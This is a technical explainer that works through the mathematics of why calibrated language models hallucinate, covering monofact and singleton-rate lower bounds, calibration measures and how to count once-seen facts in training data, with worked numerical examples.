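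More sparsity would shrink the term. If each lunch report also gave one of a thousand reasons and one of a thousand companions, there would be a trillion false versions for each true one, and the term would return to 0.0003. Kalai and Vempala say that Corollary 2 is meaningful when s is much larger than the logarithm of n, that is, when the ratio of false factoids to true ones is much larger than the number of documents.

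Another way to relax the regularity assumption is to divide the factoids into types, such as celebrities' lunches and strangers' lunches, and assume regularity only within each type. Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 4 then gives a separate lower bound for each type. With k types, the sparsity term is k times as large as in the fully regular case, and the 6/δ inside the logarithm becomes 6k/δ. For ten types, the developer's two small terms would be 0.003 and 0.0072. But the developer would have to know how to sort the factoids, and the model's miscalibration would have to be small within each type.

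### When some unseen facts are easier to guess

Regular facts are harder to give up, because they are what stops a model from guessing well. Kalai and Vempala relax the assumption with a factor r. Given the training documents, no unseen factoid may be more than r times as likely to be true as the average unseen one. They relax regular probabilities in the same way, so that no unseen factoid has more than r times the average expected probability. When r is 1, these are the original assumptions. Corollary 3 uses both relaxed versions, and its sparsity term is

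3re^(−s)/δ.

Their example is a world in which each person has exactly one lunch a day, a random food at a random place. Factoids about the same lunch are negatively correlated, because a document that reports Alexa's lunch on Tuesday rules out every other lunch for her that day. Suppose there are 1,000 meals, each with a million possible combinations of food and place, and the training documents cover 632 of the meals. About 632 million of the billion unseen factoids are then certainly false. Each factoid about the other 368 meals still has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, which is about 2.7 times the average for all unseen factoids.

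If the documents covered all but one of the meals, the ratio would be 1,000. Because r has to cover every possible training collection, Kalai and Vempala can show only that it is at most the number of people times the number of dates. At 99% confidence, that limit makes the sparsity term 0.3 for 1,000 meals and 300 for a million. They note that requiring the assumption to hold only for most training collections would allow a smaller r.

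For this world, we can avoid r by going back to Theorem 1. The largest chance that an unseen factoid is true is one in a million. Its largest expected probability is a thousandth of that, since each true lunch accounts for a thousandth of the documents. Multiplying this by the number of seen facts, which is at most 1,000, adds at most another one in a million. The average shortfall is therefore at most two in a million, exactly as in a perfectly regular world. Knowing that some lunches are impossible does not make the remaining ones easier to guess. The same reasoning applies to birthdays, so the violation of regularity doesn't weaken their bound. It is weak only because each person has just 364 wrong dates.

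Predictable habits are a much more serious problem. Suppose Ben had the same sandwich at the same café on all fifty days that the documents cover, so there is a 90% chance that he had it the next day too. The factoid that he did is more than two million times as likely to be true as the average unseen factoid. With r that large, Corollary 3 gives no useful bound. Theorem 1 doesn't help either, because its limit on the average shortfall is now at least 0.9. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that r becomes prohibitively large when people eat predictably, and that a model may then actually hallucinate less, because it can learn the habits.

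They deal with this by leaving facts about such people off the list of factoids. A document about Ben's lunch then counts as stating no factoid, and the bound applies to facts about everyone else. If a quarter of the developer's singletons were about people like Ben, the monofact rate would fall from 0.4 to 0.3 and the lower bound from 0.39 to about 0.29. Facts that follow from other facts must also be left off the list. For example, if a document says that Alexa had lunch at Salumeria on Tuesday, then she has certainly eaten there at some point, even if no document says so.

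We can also keep the partly predictable facts and accept a weaker bound. If each unseen factoid has at most a probability β of being true, then on average at most a fraction β of the probability the model puts on unseen factoids goes to true ones. Its average hallucination rate is therefore at least (1 − β) times its innovation rate, a bound that weakens gradually as unseen facts become easier to guess. For example, if β is 0.5 and the innovation rate is 0.4, the model states a falsehood in at least 20% of its documents on average.

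*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for science, where the aim is to produce true statements that nobody has made before. Under the original assumptions, a model gives almost no probability to such statements. The paper therefore adds a *frontier* of plausible candidates, each with a probability between α and β of being true, and keeps the regularity assumption for all other unseen statements. On the frontier, the ratio of expected discoveries to expected falsehoods is between α/(1 − α) and β/(1 − β). If α is 0.1 and β is 0.5, a model produces on average between one and nine falsehoods for each discovery there.

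They also prove that the monofact rate limits discovery from both sides. Apart from small terms, the expected probability of a discovery is at most

β × (monofact rate + miscalibration)

and at least

α × (1 − ρ) × (monofact rate − miscalibration),

where ρ is the share of the model's unseen statements that are off the frontier. For this they assume that no group used to measure calibration contains both seen and frontier statements. With a monofact rate of 0.4, no miscalibration, ρ = 0.5 and the same α and β, the probability of a discovery is between 2% and 20%. Uzunoglu and colleagues acknowledge that α and β are difficult to estimate in practice, so nobody can yet calculate such a range for a real science.

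In one experiment, researchers trained an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, to propose chemical formulas from a description of a material. They varied the monofact rate, which here was the share of training examples whose combination of elements occurred only once. On materials held out from the same database, a higher rate led to more correct formulas that were not in the training data and more hallucinations. This fits the theory but does not test its numerical predictions. The researchers built each training set to have a chosen monofact rate, so the sets were not independent draws from one source, and the rate did not estimate a missing mass. They also counted combinations of elements rather than individual materials.

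### Low loss is not enough

The bound is useful only for models that are close to calibrated. Low log loss is not a substitute for calibration, as Kalai and Vempala showed with a model that writes "yay" 99% of the time.

A simple change can reduce such a model's hallucination much further while adding little loss. Suppose a program uses the original model with probability w and writes "yay" otherwise. It hallucinates with probability at most w, and its loss is at most log₂(1/w) bits higher than the original model's.

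| Share of outputs from the original model | Highest possible hallucination rate | Largest extra loss per document |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.3 bits |
| 1% | 1% | 6.6 bits |
| One in a million | One in a million | 19.9 bits |

For a long document, even 20 bits is a small increase. Kalai and Vempala point out that the program could copy training documents instead of writing "yay", and would then look far more sensible. They leave open whether some other argument could derive a hallucination rate from accuracy alone, and suggest starting from Vitaly Feldman's work on why accurate models have to memorise their training data.

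*Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) starts from log loss and adds a limit on memory. It studies a program that has to store a set of random facts and then give its confidence that a statement is one of them. The best use of limited memory is to give the same high confidence to every fact and to a fraction q of the non-facts. This takes log₂(1/q) bits per fact, so with ten bits per fact, about one non-fact in a thousand gets the same confidence as a fact. Any confidence threshold that rejects these non-facts also rejects all the facts.

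By contrast, a filter could find the invented lunches in the earlier example. The memory argument also applies to facts that appear many times in the training data, which the Good–Turing bound does not cover. But the memory argument is about recognising facts rather than writing text, so it does not give the rate at which a model's documents contain falsehoods.

### Are real models calibrated?

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested whether models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers. For each question, they drew 50 answers from a model and grouped those that meant the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the 50 answers as the model's confidence. If a model is calibrated in this sense, its most common answer is right on 70% of the questions where its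 confidence is 70%.

They ran more than 650 such evaluations, on models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the models that had only been pretrained were well calibrated when they answered directly, and small ones did about as well as large ones. Further training often made models overconfident. In one family of models, training on example answers did little harm to calibration, but later direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer some answers to others, made the model significantly miscalibrated. On mathematics problems, letting a model reason before it answered also spoiled its calibration, even without further training.

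Nakkiran and colleagues explain this pattern with the same kind of argument as before, that a miscalibrated model could lower its loss by adjusting its probabilities. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of its confidence levels would lower its loss. They then assume, without a full proof, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict the probability of each of its possible answers before it starts writing, which it seldom can when it has to work through a problem first.

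These results make it more plausible that pretrained models are roughly calibrated, but they don't give a value for the miscalibration term in the bound. That term compares how often a model and people state factoids when nobody has asked a question. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that it may be computationally intractable to measure, because each factoid can be worded in a huge number of ways. How the factoids are grouped matters less. For example, if each group contains factoids whose probabilities differ by at most 1%, a developer can compare the model's total probability for each group with the true total, and the lower bound falls by one percentage point.

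Repeating the training data can also worsen calibration. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained their materials model on the same examples three or five times instead of once. The calibration error then increased with the monofact rate, and a higher monofact rate no longer led to more discoveries. Their theory predicts a weaker relationship here because miscalibration widens the gap between the theory's upper and lower bounds.

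Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that a model can still avoid hallucinating if it abstains or gives up some calibration. The technical paper behind OpenAI's plain-language summary describes a program that never hallucinates because it answers only from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The paper concludes that only base models, which have been through pretraining alone, inevitably hallucinate, and that they do so because pretraining pushes them towards calibration.

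### Could the lower bound be higher?

Kalai and Vempala show that no general lower bound for calibrated models can be appreciably higher than the monofact rate. They describe an algorithm that memorises the training facts and scatters the remaining probability over everything else:

1. Calculate the monofact rate from the training documents.
2. Divide that much probability equally among all the unseen factoids.
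3. Divide the rest equally among the seen ones.
4. Choose one fixed wording for each factoid, and write that.

The model assigns unseen factoids a total probability equal to the monofact rate, so its hallucination rate cannot exceed that rate. It has at most two groups of factoids, seen and unseen, and its miscalibration is at most the difference between the monofact rate and the missing mass. By the two-sided Good–Turing margin, this difference is at most 3√(ln(4/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ, or 0.0073 for a million documents at 99% confidence. With a monofact rate of 0.4, the model hallucinates in at most 40% of its documents, while the lower bound is about 38.6% if the world is sparse and regular.

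The algorithm works in every world, whether or not its facts follow a pattern. In a world where what people eat is predictable, a better algorithm might hallucinate much less and still be calibrated, so the monofact rate is not a lower bound on hallucination there.

It also produces a nearly useless model. Suppose 400,000 of the million documents state singletons and the other 600,000 all state the same fact. The algorithm gives that fact the same probability as each singleton, about 1.5 in a million, although the fact appears in 60% of real documents. The model is still almost perfectly calibrated, because calibration depends only on the total probability of all the seen facts. Kalai and Vempala call the algorithm "neither efficient nor a good LM".

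### Innovation without calibration

Das and Srivastava ask what happens if a developer gives up calibration. They keep the assumptions of sparsity and regular facts but drop regular probabilities. If K is the largest possible number of true factoids, then each unseen factoid has a probability of at most K/|U| of being true, conditional on the training documents. This is about one in a million in the example with 1,000 true lunches and a billion false ones.

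Their Theorem 3.3 says that if a model gives any probability at all to unseen factoids, it gives some to false ones with probability at least

1 − K/|U|.

This follows because any unseen factoid that the model might state is false with at least that probability. Conversely, a false factoid is always unseen. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination.

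A tiny probability of hallucinating would hardly matter, so they also bound the rate. Theorem 4.1 says that for any δ greater than K/|U|, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δ|U|)).

The proof uses Markov's inequality again. The expected share of lucky guesses among the model's unseen statements is at most K/|U|, so the share exceeds K/(δ|U|) with probability at most δ. In the lunch example, with 99% confidence, at least 99.99% of what the model says outside its training data is false. The number of documents does not appear in this bound.

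Theorem 4.2 covers the case where δ is as small as K/|U|. With probability at least 1 − K/|U|,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation rate/(K + 1).

If a model spreads its probability on unseen factoids so that none gets more than 1/(K + 1) of the total, the true ones, of which there are at most K, get at most K/(K + 1), and the false ones get at least 1/(K + 1). If some unseen factoid gets more than 1/(K + 1) of the total, it is probably false, and its probability alone is enough to satisfy the bound.

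Theorem 4.2 holds with slightly higher probability than Theorem 4.1, but its bound is much weaker. For a model with an innovation rate of 0.368, Theorem 4.2 guarantees a hallucination rate of at least 0.00037, with a one-in-a-million chance of failure. Theorem 4.1 guarantees a rate of at least 0.184, with a two-in-a-million chance of failure.

To compare these results with Kalai and Vempala's, Das and Srivastava have to relate the innovation rate to the missing mass, which brings calibration back in. Combined with Theorem 4.1, this gives

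hallucination rate ≥ missing mass/(K + 1) − 1/(δ|U|) − miscalibration

with probability at least 1 − δ. They present it as an improvement on Corollary 2, because it does not get worse as the number of documents grows. But dividing by K + 1 is extremely costly. The table compares the guarantees for a million true facts, a trillion false ones, a million documents, a missing mass of 0.4 and a perfectly calibrated model.

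| Result | Regular probabilities assumed? | Confidence | Guaranteed hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala, Corollary 1 | Yes | 99% | 0.3998 |
| Kalai and Vempala, Corollary 2 | No | 99% | None |
| Das and Srivastava, from Theorem 4.1 | No | 99% | 4 in ten million |
| Das and Srivastava, from Theorem 4.2 | No | 99.9999% | 4 in ten trillion |

A lower bound of four in ten million is only formally better than zero. A miscalibration of one in a million would cancel it, and no real model is likely to be that close to calibrated. Das and Srivastava acknowledge that their bound is looser by the factor K + 1, and claim only to have recovered the earlier conclusion qualitatively.

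The division by K + 1 comes from the worst grouping. A single unseen fact might hold all the missing mass and share a group with a million seen facts whose probabilities are practically zero. Averaging would then leave the unseen fact with about a millionth of its probability. Das and Srivastava's proof allows for any grouping, even one chosen by someone who knows the true distribution, so it has to cover this case.

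The theorems are much more useful when a developer measures the innovation rate directly, which only requires sampling the model's statements and searching the training data for them. If 40% of the sampled factoids are new, and false factoids outnumber true ones by a million to one, Theorem 4.1 implies that practically all of that 40% is false, whether or not the model is calibrated. The argument then depends entirely on the regular-facts assumption. Relaxing that assumption changes K/(δ|U|) to rK/(δ|U|), so a few people who eat predictably are enough to make this bound uninformative too.

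Das and Srivastava suggest treating a model that can look things up as a single system whose seen facts include everything it can retrieve. Such a system may still state things that are in neither its training data nor its sources, and it will then hallucinate for the same reason as a model without retrieval. But if people or programs check a model's statements and the developer retrains it on the results, this feedback adds evidence about what is true beyond the training documents, and the model may be able to say new things with fewer falsehoods.

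## Deriving the bound for questions with one right answer

People mostly use language models by asking them questions, and a model that lacks an answer can respond "I don't know". The bound for a model that writes without a prompt covers neither questions nor abstentions, and it is weak for birthdays. Kalai and colleagues derived a version that covers both and is much stronger for birthdays. It is Theorem 2 in OpenAI's September 2025 preprint and Theorem 3 in the paper *Nature* published in April 2026.

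The preprint begins with a question of this kind, Adam Kalai's birthday. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the date three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. We would expect a model that has spread its probability over the calendar to give a different date each time.

### The setting

Each training example consists of a question and a response. The questions come from a fixed distribution, and some may be far more common than others. Each question has its own list of possible answers, exactly one of which is correct, and a fixed probability of being answered. Otherwise, the response is "I don't know", which always counts as valid.

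The key assumption is that the correct answer to each question is chosen uniformly at random from a list of possible answers, independently of the other questions. For a birthday, the list has 365 dates. Each answer has one fixed wording, which a question can ensure by specifying the date format.

A learning algorithm turns N such examples into a model. The *error rate* is the probability that the model gives a wrong answer to a new question from the same distribution. Abstaining does not count as an error, so the error rate is the hallucination rate for this setting.

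The random choice of answers replaces the assumption of regular facts, and the number of wrong answers per question replaces sparsity. Many more people may ask about a celebrity's birthday than a stranger's, but that doesn't help anyone guess either date. Twins would violate the assumption that answers are independent, because one twin's birthday reveals the other's.

The bound assumes that training data consist of dialogues drawn from the same distribution as users' questions. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real training data do not, and say that one may expect even higher error rates as a result. That is plausible for unusual questions, but the error rate can also be lower. If users ask mostly about famous people, they will rarely ask about facts the model doesn't know.

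### Counting questions with one answer

A question is a singleton if exactly one training example contains an answer to it. Abstentions don't count as answers, so a question with one answer and five abstentions is still a singleton. The *singleton rate* is the number of singletons divided by N, the total number of training examples, including abstentions.

Suppose ten training examples ask about the birthdays of six people:

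| Person | Answers | Abstentions | Singleton? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 0 | No |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Dev | 0 | 1 | No |
| Ema | 2 | 0 | No |
| Finn | 0 | 1 | No |

Two of the ten examples are singletons, so the singleton rate is 0.2. The unanswered questions are those about Dev, Finn and everyone else not in the table.

The singleton rate estimates the probability that the next example will answer a question that no training example answered. We can call this probability the *missing mass of answers*. It is the sum, over all questions unanswered in training, of each question's probability multiplied by its probability of getting an answer, so questions that nobody can answer add nothing.

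The ordinary Good–Turing estimate does not fit this quantity because it includes the chance that the next example will be a new abstention. It treats each distinct pair of question and response as an item, so the abstentions about Ben, Dev and Finn count as singletons too, and the estimate is 0.5. Kalai and colleagues therefore merge all abstentions into a single item. This item occurs three times in the table, so it is not a singleton and the estimate is 0.2.

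The merged item is a singleton only if the sample contains exactly one abstention, so the Good–Turing estimate for the merged sample exceeds the singleton rate by at most 1/N.

Merging also affects the missing mass. If the sample contains no abstentions, the merged item is unseen, and its whole probability counts towards the ordinary missing mass. Let δ be the probability of failure we accept. If the probability of abstaining is at least ln(5/δ)/N, the probability that all N examples contain answers is at most δ/5. So, with probability at least 1 − δ/5, the merged item adds at most ln(5/δ)/N to the missing mass.

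The remaining failure probability of 4δ/5 goes to the original two-sided Good–Turing bound, which then has a margin of 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(5/δ)/N). Adding the allowance for merging and simplifying gives Lemma 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the missing mass of answers and the singleton rate differ by at most

4.42 √(ln(5/δ)/N).

For a million examples at 99% confidence, this margin is 1.1 percentage points. The constant is larger than necessary, since the same steps would work with 3.84. Before the simplification, the margin is only about 0.6 points, almost all of it from the original bound, so abstentions barely reduce the estimate's accuracy.

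### Judging answers to questions the data never answered

Kalai and colleagues connect the missing mass to errors through the simpler task of judging whether a response is valid. Half of the test cases are real responses from the training distribution, and half are random wrong answers. Any language model can act as the judge. Let K be the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The judge accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and otherwise rejects it.

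The training data contains no information about the correct answer to a question it leaves unanswered, so it makes no difference whether we draw that answer at random before or after training. We can therefore suppose that we draw the answers after training is over and the judge's decisions are fixed. Kalai and colleagues call this the "key trick" of the proof.

Suppose the judge accepts 73 of the 365 possible dates for Dev's birthday, or 20%. When we draw the real birthday, the judge has an 80% chance of rejecting it. When we show the judge a random wrong date, it has a 20% chance of accepting it. The two kinds of test case are equally common, so the judge is wrong half the time. Accepting more dates would make the judge reject the right one less often but accept wrong ones more often by the same amount, so its average error rate is 50% however many dates it accepts.

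A judge can make no errors on questions that the training data answered, but training does not help it with the others. On average, its overall error rate is therefore at least half the missing mass of answers.

A lucky judge might do better than average. This would matter if one unanswered question had a large share of the probability, because a single lucky decision could then remove much of the error. But the training data probably answer every question that common. For a million examples at 99% confidence, the proof can assume that no unanswered question accounts for more than about 20 in a million answered examples. The missing mass therefore consists of many small, independent contributions, and Hoeffding's inequality shows that good and bad luck mostly cancel. Twice the judge's error rate is at least the missing mass of answers minus

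√(2 ln(3N/δ) ln(6/δ)/N),

which is 1.6 percentage points in this example.

### From judging to answering

Whenever the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model gives that answer a probability above 1/K, which adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. Whenever the judge rejects valid responses, the model gives them at most 2/K per question, so if it puts as much probability below the threshold as real text does, nearly all of that probability is on wrong answers. Together,

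error rate ≥ 2 × judge's error rate − 2/K − calibration error.

A response is above the judge's threshold if the model gives it a probability greater than 1/K. The *calibration error* here is the difference between the probability that a response from the model is above the threshold and the probability that a response from real text is. For example, if 85% of the model's responses and 80% of real ones are above the threshold, the calibration error is 0.05.

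Kalai and Vempala's miscalibration measure compares the two distributions in every group of similar probabilities. Suppose three groups account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the model's output, but 40%, 40% and 20% of real text. Miscalibration by their measure is 0.1. If only the first two groups are above the threshold, the new calibration error is zero, because those groups total 80% in both distributions. With groups formed from the model's exact probabilities, the new measure can never exceed the old one, so the new theorem requires only a weaker form of calibration.

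This calibration error is also much easier to measure. OpenAI's preprint notes that an auditor can compare the share of real responses above the threshold with the share of generated ones. With 10,000 of each, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.7 percentage points. The auditor would still need questions for which each answer has only one wording.

Suppose the missing mass of answers is 0.2, real text always gives an answer, and the model gets every question in its training data right. Here are three ways it could treat the other birthdays:

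| Response to an unanswered question | Error rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a date at random, with probability 1/365 each | 0.1995 | 0 |
| Always gives the same arbitrary date | 0.1995 | 0.1995 |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0 | 0.2 |

The second model shows that poor calibration doesn't necessarily reduce hallucination. Its calibration error is large enough to make the lower bound useless, yet it is wrong just as often as the first model. The third model avoids errors by abstaining much more often than abstentions appear in real text. It could bring its calibration error back to zero by spreading probability thinly over wrong answers to questions it knows, but giving those answers would also be an error.

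### Calibration matters only if the model can abstain

The argument about late draws also applies to the model's answers. If a birthday is drawn at random after training, any date the model gives is wrong with probability 364/365, whether or not the model is calibrated. On unanswered questions, its average error rate is therefore 364/365 times the rate at which it answers. The theorem requires calibration because a model could otherwise avoid these errors by abstaining, and a calibrated model cannot abstain much more often than abstentions occur in real text.

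*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) proves a related result for models that have some information about the answer. It concerns models that compute for longer before responding but do not look anything up. If a question has m equally likely answers, the probability of a wrong answer is at least

probability of answering − (I + 1)/log₂ m,

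where I is the information, in bits, that the trained model contains about the correct answer. Longer computation can't increase I. For a birthday about which the model has no information, the second term is 0.12, so the direct argument gives a stronger bound. With one bit of information the term is 0.23, and a model that always answers is still wrong at least 77% of the time.

The direct argument also works when a question has few possible answers, whereas the general formula fails. For a multiple-choice question with four options, K is 3 and the formula subtracts 2/3. For a yes-or-no question, it subtracts 2, which leaves no useful bound. Because K is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, a single yes-or-no question, even one that people rarely ask, makes the bound useless for the whole list. A developer should therefore apply the theorem to one kind of question at a time.

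For multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound with no calibration term. If every question has at least C choices, then for some threshold

error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × judge's error rate.

The proof uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1, so the judge accepts each response with exactly the probability that the model gives it. The judge therefore rejects the correct answer as often as the model fails to give it, which relates the judge's error rate to the model's.

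This result covers errors unrelated to rare facts. Suppose a trigram model must choose "her mind" or "his mind" to complete two sentences that break off at "completely out of", one about a woman and one about a man. It uses only the previous two words, which are "out of" in both cases, so it gives "her mind" the same probability after either sentence. When used to classify completions as correct or incorrect, it is wrong half the time, and with two choices the bound gives an error rate of at least 2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 50%. More training data would not help, because the model cannot use the words that distinguish the sentences.

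### Both sides of the theorem

Combining the judge's error with the singleton rate gives the lower bound. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration error.

The probability is over both the random choice of correct answers and the training examples. For any other confidence level 1 − δ, the third term is 6 ln(3N/δ)/√N.

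The improvement for birthdays comes from the second term, which is 2/364, or about 0.0055, compared with 0.82 in the unprompted bound. The earlier proof used Markov's inequality, which allows for the possibility that nearly all of a model's guesses are right. Here the answers to different questions are independent, so a model is extremely unlikely to guess right on many questions at once.

The third term is less favourable. For a million examples it is 0.118, about nineteen times the sampling term in the unprompted bound. Much of its size comes from a simplification at the end of the proof, which replaces square roots of logarithms with the logarithms themselves. Adding the two margins from the proof instead gives 0.027.

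The second half of the theorem shows that a calibrated model need not do much worse than the lower bound. Kalai and colleagues describe an algorithm that works as follows:

1. For each question that the training data answered, memorise the answer, and give it or abstain as often as real text does.
2. For every other question, abstain as often as real text does.
3. When not abstaining on one of these other questions, pick an answer at random from the list.

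The model has no calibration error at any threshold. For each unanswered question, every possible answer has the same probability, so a threshold either includes all of them or none, and their total is correct. Each guess has a small chance of being right. With probability at least 99%,

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(L + 1) + 13/√N,

where L is the largest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays and a very large sample, the upper and lower bounds are only about half a percentage point apart.

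Unlike Kalai and Vempala's memorising algorithm, this one reproduces real text exactly wherever the training data contain an answer, so it would be a useful model. But it must be given how often each question is answered in real text, which the setting treats as fixed in advance.

The algorithm also shows why abstentions in the training data do not eliminate hallucination. Suppose half of all training examples say "I don't know", and the other half would have a singleton rate of 0.2 on their own. The overall singleton rate is then 0.1, because the abstentions increase N. The model makes about half as many errors per question because it answers only half the questions, so about 20% of the answers it gives are still wrong. It has learned how often people abstain, but that frequency does not indicate what is missing from its own training data.

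### Twenty per cent of birthdays

Suppose the singleton rate for birthdays is 0.20 and the model is perfectly calibrated. The table gives the bounds at 99% confidence, including the lower bound that follows from the proof without its final simplification.

| Training examples | Term for sample size | Lower bound in the theorem | Lower bound without the simplification | Upper bound for the memorising algorithm |
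|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None | None | 0.33 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.118 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.015 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

With 10,000 examples, the formula gives a lower bound of about −0.71, which guarantees nothing. The bound first becomes positive at about 330,000 examples. It stays below 0.1945 however large the sample, because the formula always subtracts 2/364.

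N and the singleton rate must be computed from the same examples. If the rate is for birthdays alone, N is the number of examples about birthdays, and the calibration error must also be for birthday questions. So the third term may not be small even if the training collection has trillions of words.

Kalai and colleagues summarise the bound by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model hallucinates on at least 20% of them. This is a good approximation for a very large sample and a well-calibrated model, but it is slightly too strong as a guarantee. If the missing mass of answers is exactly 0.2, the memorising algorithm is calibrated and errs on 19.95% of questions. The accompanying formula uses a sign for "at least approximately", but the summary leaves out "approximately".

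More seriously, "20% of birthday facts" sounds like a share of distinct facts, while the singleton rate is a share of training examples. Suppose a million examples state the birthdays of 100,000 people. If 20,000 birthdays appear once and the other 80,000 appear about twelve times each, then 20% of the birthdays are singletons, but the singleton rate is only 2%. The memorising algorithm would be wrong on about 2% of questions.

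The memorising algorithm correctly answers every question about a birthday that appears once in the training data. It errs only on birthdays that the data never state, and the singletons are used only to estimate how often questions about those birthdays come up. A real model may also fail to remember a birthday it saw once, but the theorem does not count this further source of error.

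## Counting once-seen facts and comparing the bound with experiment

To count once-seen facts in real text, we need a rule for deciding when two documents state the same fact. Kalai and Vempala allow many documents to state one factoid, because there are usually many ways to word it, but they leave the choice of factoids to whoever applies the bound. That choice can change the monofact rate several times over. Take these ten posts:

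1. Alexa had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria on Tuesday.
2. On Tuesday, Alexa ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria.
3. Alexa had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria on Wednesday.
4. Ben had soup at the Corner Café on Monday.
5. Ben had soup at the Corner Café on Monday.
6. Ben had tomato soup at the Corner Café on Monday.
7. Carla had a salad at Salumeria on Friday.
8. Carla's lunch on Friday was a salad at Salumeria.
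9. Dev had curry at home on Monday.
10. Ema had noodles at the station on Thursday.

| What has to match | Singletons | Monofact rate |
|---|---|---|
| The exact wording | 8 | 0.8 |
| The meaning, in every detail | 4 | 0.4 |
| The meaning, ignoring the kind of soup | 3 | 0.3 |
| The meaning, ignoring the kind of soup and the day | 2 | 0.2 |

Merging facts never raises the rate, because a merged fact occurs at least twice. Merging two singletons removes both from the count, and merging a singleton with a repeated fact removes one. Splitting facts never lowers the rate.

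Matching the exact wording is too strict. "Alexa's Tuesday lunch was a tuna sandwich from Salumeria" would count as unseen, although the first post shows it is true. Counting rewordings as unseen breaks the assumption of regular facts, and a model could produce any number of new true statements by rewording old ones.

A loose rule has a different drawback. In the earlier lunch example, a million false versions of each lunch kept the sparsity term at 0.0003. If we ignore the place, only about a thousand false versions remain and the term rises to 0.3. A model that names the wrong restaurant would also no longer count as hallucinating, since we have to apply the same rule to the training data and the model's output.

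For citations, Kalai and Vempala suggest that the list of factoids leave out minor variants, such as versions that differ only in an author's middle name. These variants are neither clearly facts nor clearly hallucinations.

### Finding the matches

In a large collection, a program has to do the matching, and its mistakes can matter far more than the sampling error. Suppose a million documents contain 200,000 singletons and 100,000 facts that occur twice each. If the program fails to match one in ten of those pairs, it reports 20,000 false singletons, and the monofact rate rises from 20% to 22%. The one-sided margin for a sample this large is only 0.56 percentage points.

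Wrong merges are even harder to avoid because each singleton has almost a million possible partners. If the program wrongly matches one pair in a million, and these mistakes are independent, only about 37% of the singletons remain and the rate falls to about 7%. Wrong merges are safer for a lower bound because they make the count too low.

One common way to match texts is to convert each into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compare the lists. Das and Srivastava use this method to decide whether a model's output is new. They call it new only if its cosine similarity to every training text is below 0.95, where similar texts score close to 1. A threshold like this is risky for arbitrary facts, because two sentences that give someone's birthday as 3 July and 4 July are nearly identical and could count as a match, even though at most one is true.

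A developer can avoid comparing every pair by choosing 1,000 documents at random, searching the collection for other statements of their facts, and having a person check the likely matches. The share with no match estimates the monofact rate, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points if the rate is 20%. The search has to cover the whole collection because a fact that is repeated elsewhere may occur only once in a sample. If every fact occurs ten times, the true monofact rate is zero, but about 91% of the documents in a random 1% sample would state a fact that occurs only once in that sample.

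### Raw or deduplicated text

Besides inflating the estimate of the missing mass, removing repeats changes what the model learns, which affects the calibration term.

Suppose half of all documents state one of 100 well-known facts, while the other half state facts so rare that almost none repeat. A million documents then have a monofact rate of 0.5. If a developer keeps one document per fact, about 500,100 remain, and the well-known facts fall from half of the text to 0.02%.

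A model calibrated to this altered mix would state rare facts 99.98% of the time. Nearly all of them would be false, because the training documents cover a negligible part of the rare facts. But the model's miscalibration relative to the original text is about 0.5. Subtracting this from the monofact rate of 0.5 leaves a lower bound of about zero, which is correct but useless, since the model hallucinates almost constantly.

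The count and the calibration measurement should therefore be based on the same text, preferably the text the model was meant to match. A developer can remove only copied pages, keep independent reports, and use the resulting text both to train the model and to count singletons. This changes the mix of facts much less than keeping one document per fact.

### Counting each type separately

A single monofact rate can hide large differences between kinds of fact. Suppose half of a million documents report lunches and the other half cite articles. If 300,000 lunches and 5,000 articles occur once, the combined rate is 30.5%, although nearly all the once-seen facts are about lunches.

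For separate types we can use Kalai and Vempala's Corollary 4. With k types, these bounds all hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

hallucination rate for a type ≥ its monofact rate − its miscalibration − 3ke^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6k/δ)/n).

The proof applies Corollary 1 to each type with a failure probability of δ/k, so that the probabilities add up to δ. Every type must satisfy the sparsity and regularity assumptions. For a million documents, 99% confidence and one true factoid per million false ones, the two small terms are:

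| Number of types | Sparsity term | Sampling term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0003 | 0.0062 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.0072 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.0081 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.0089 |

A few types cost little, but a thousand would make most bounds uninformative.

The rates in the formula are shares of all documents, not just documents of that type. With two types, a calibrated model would state a false lunch in at least 29.3% of its documents. If half of its documents are about lunches, at least 59% of its lunches are false. For articles, the monofact rate is 0.005 and the two small terms add up to 0.007, so the formula gives no useful bound.

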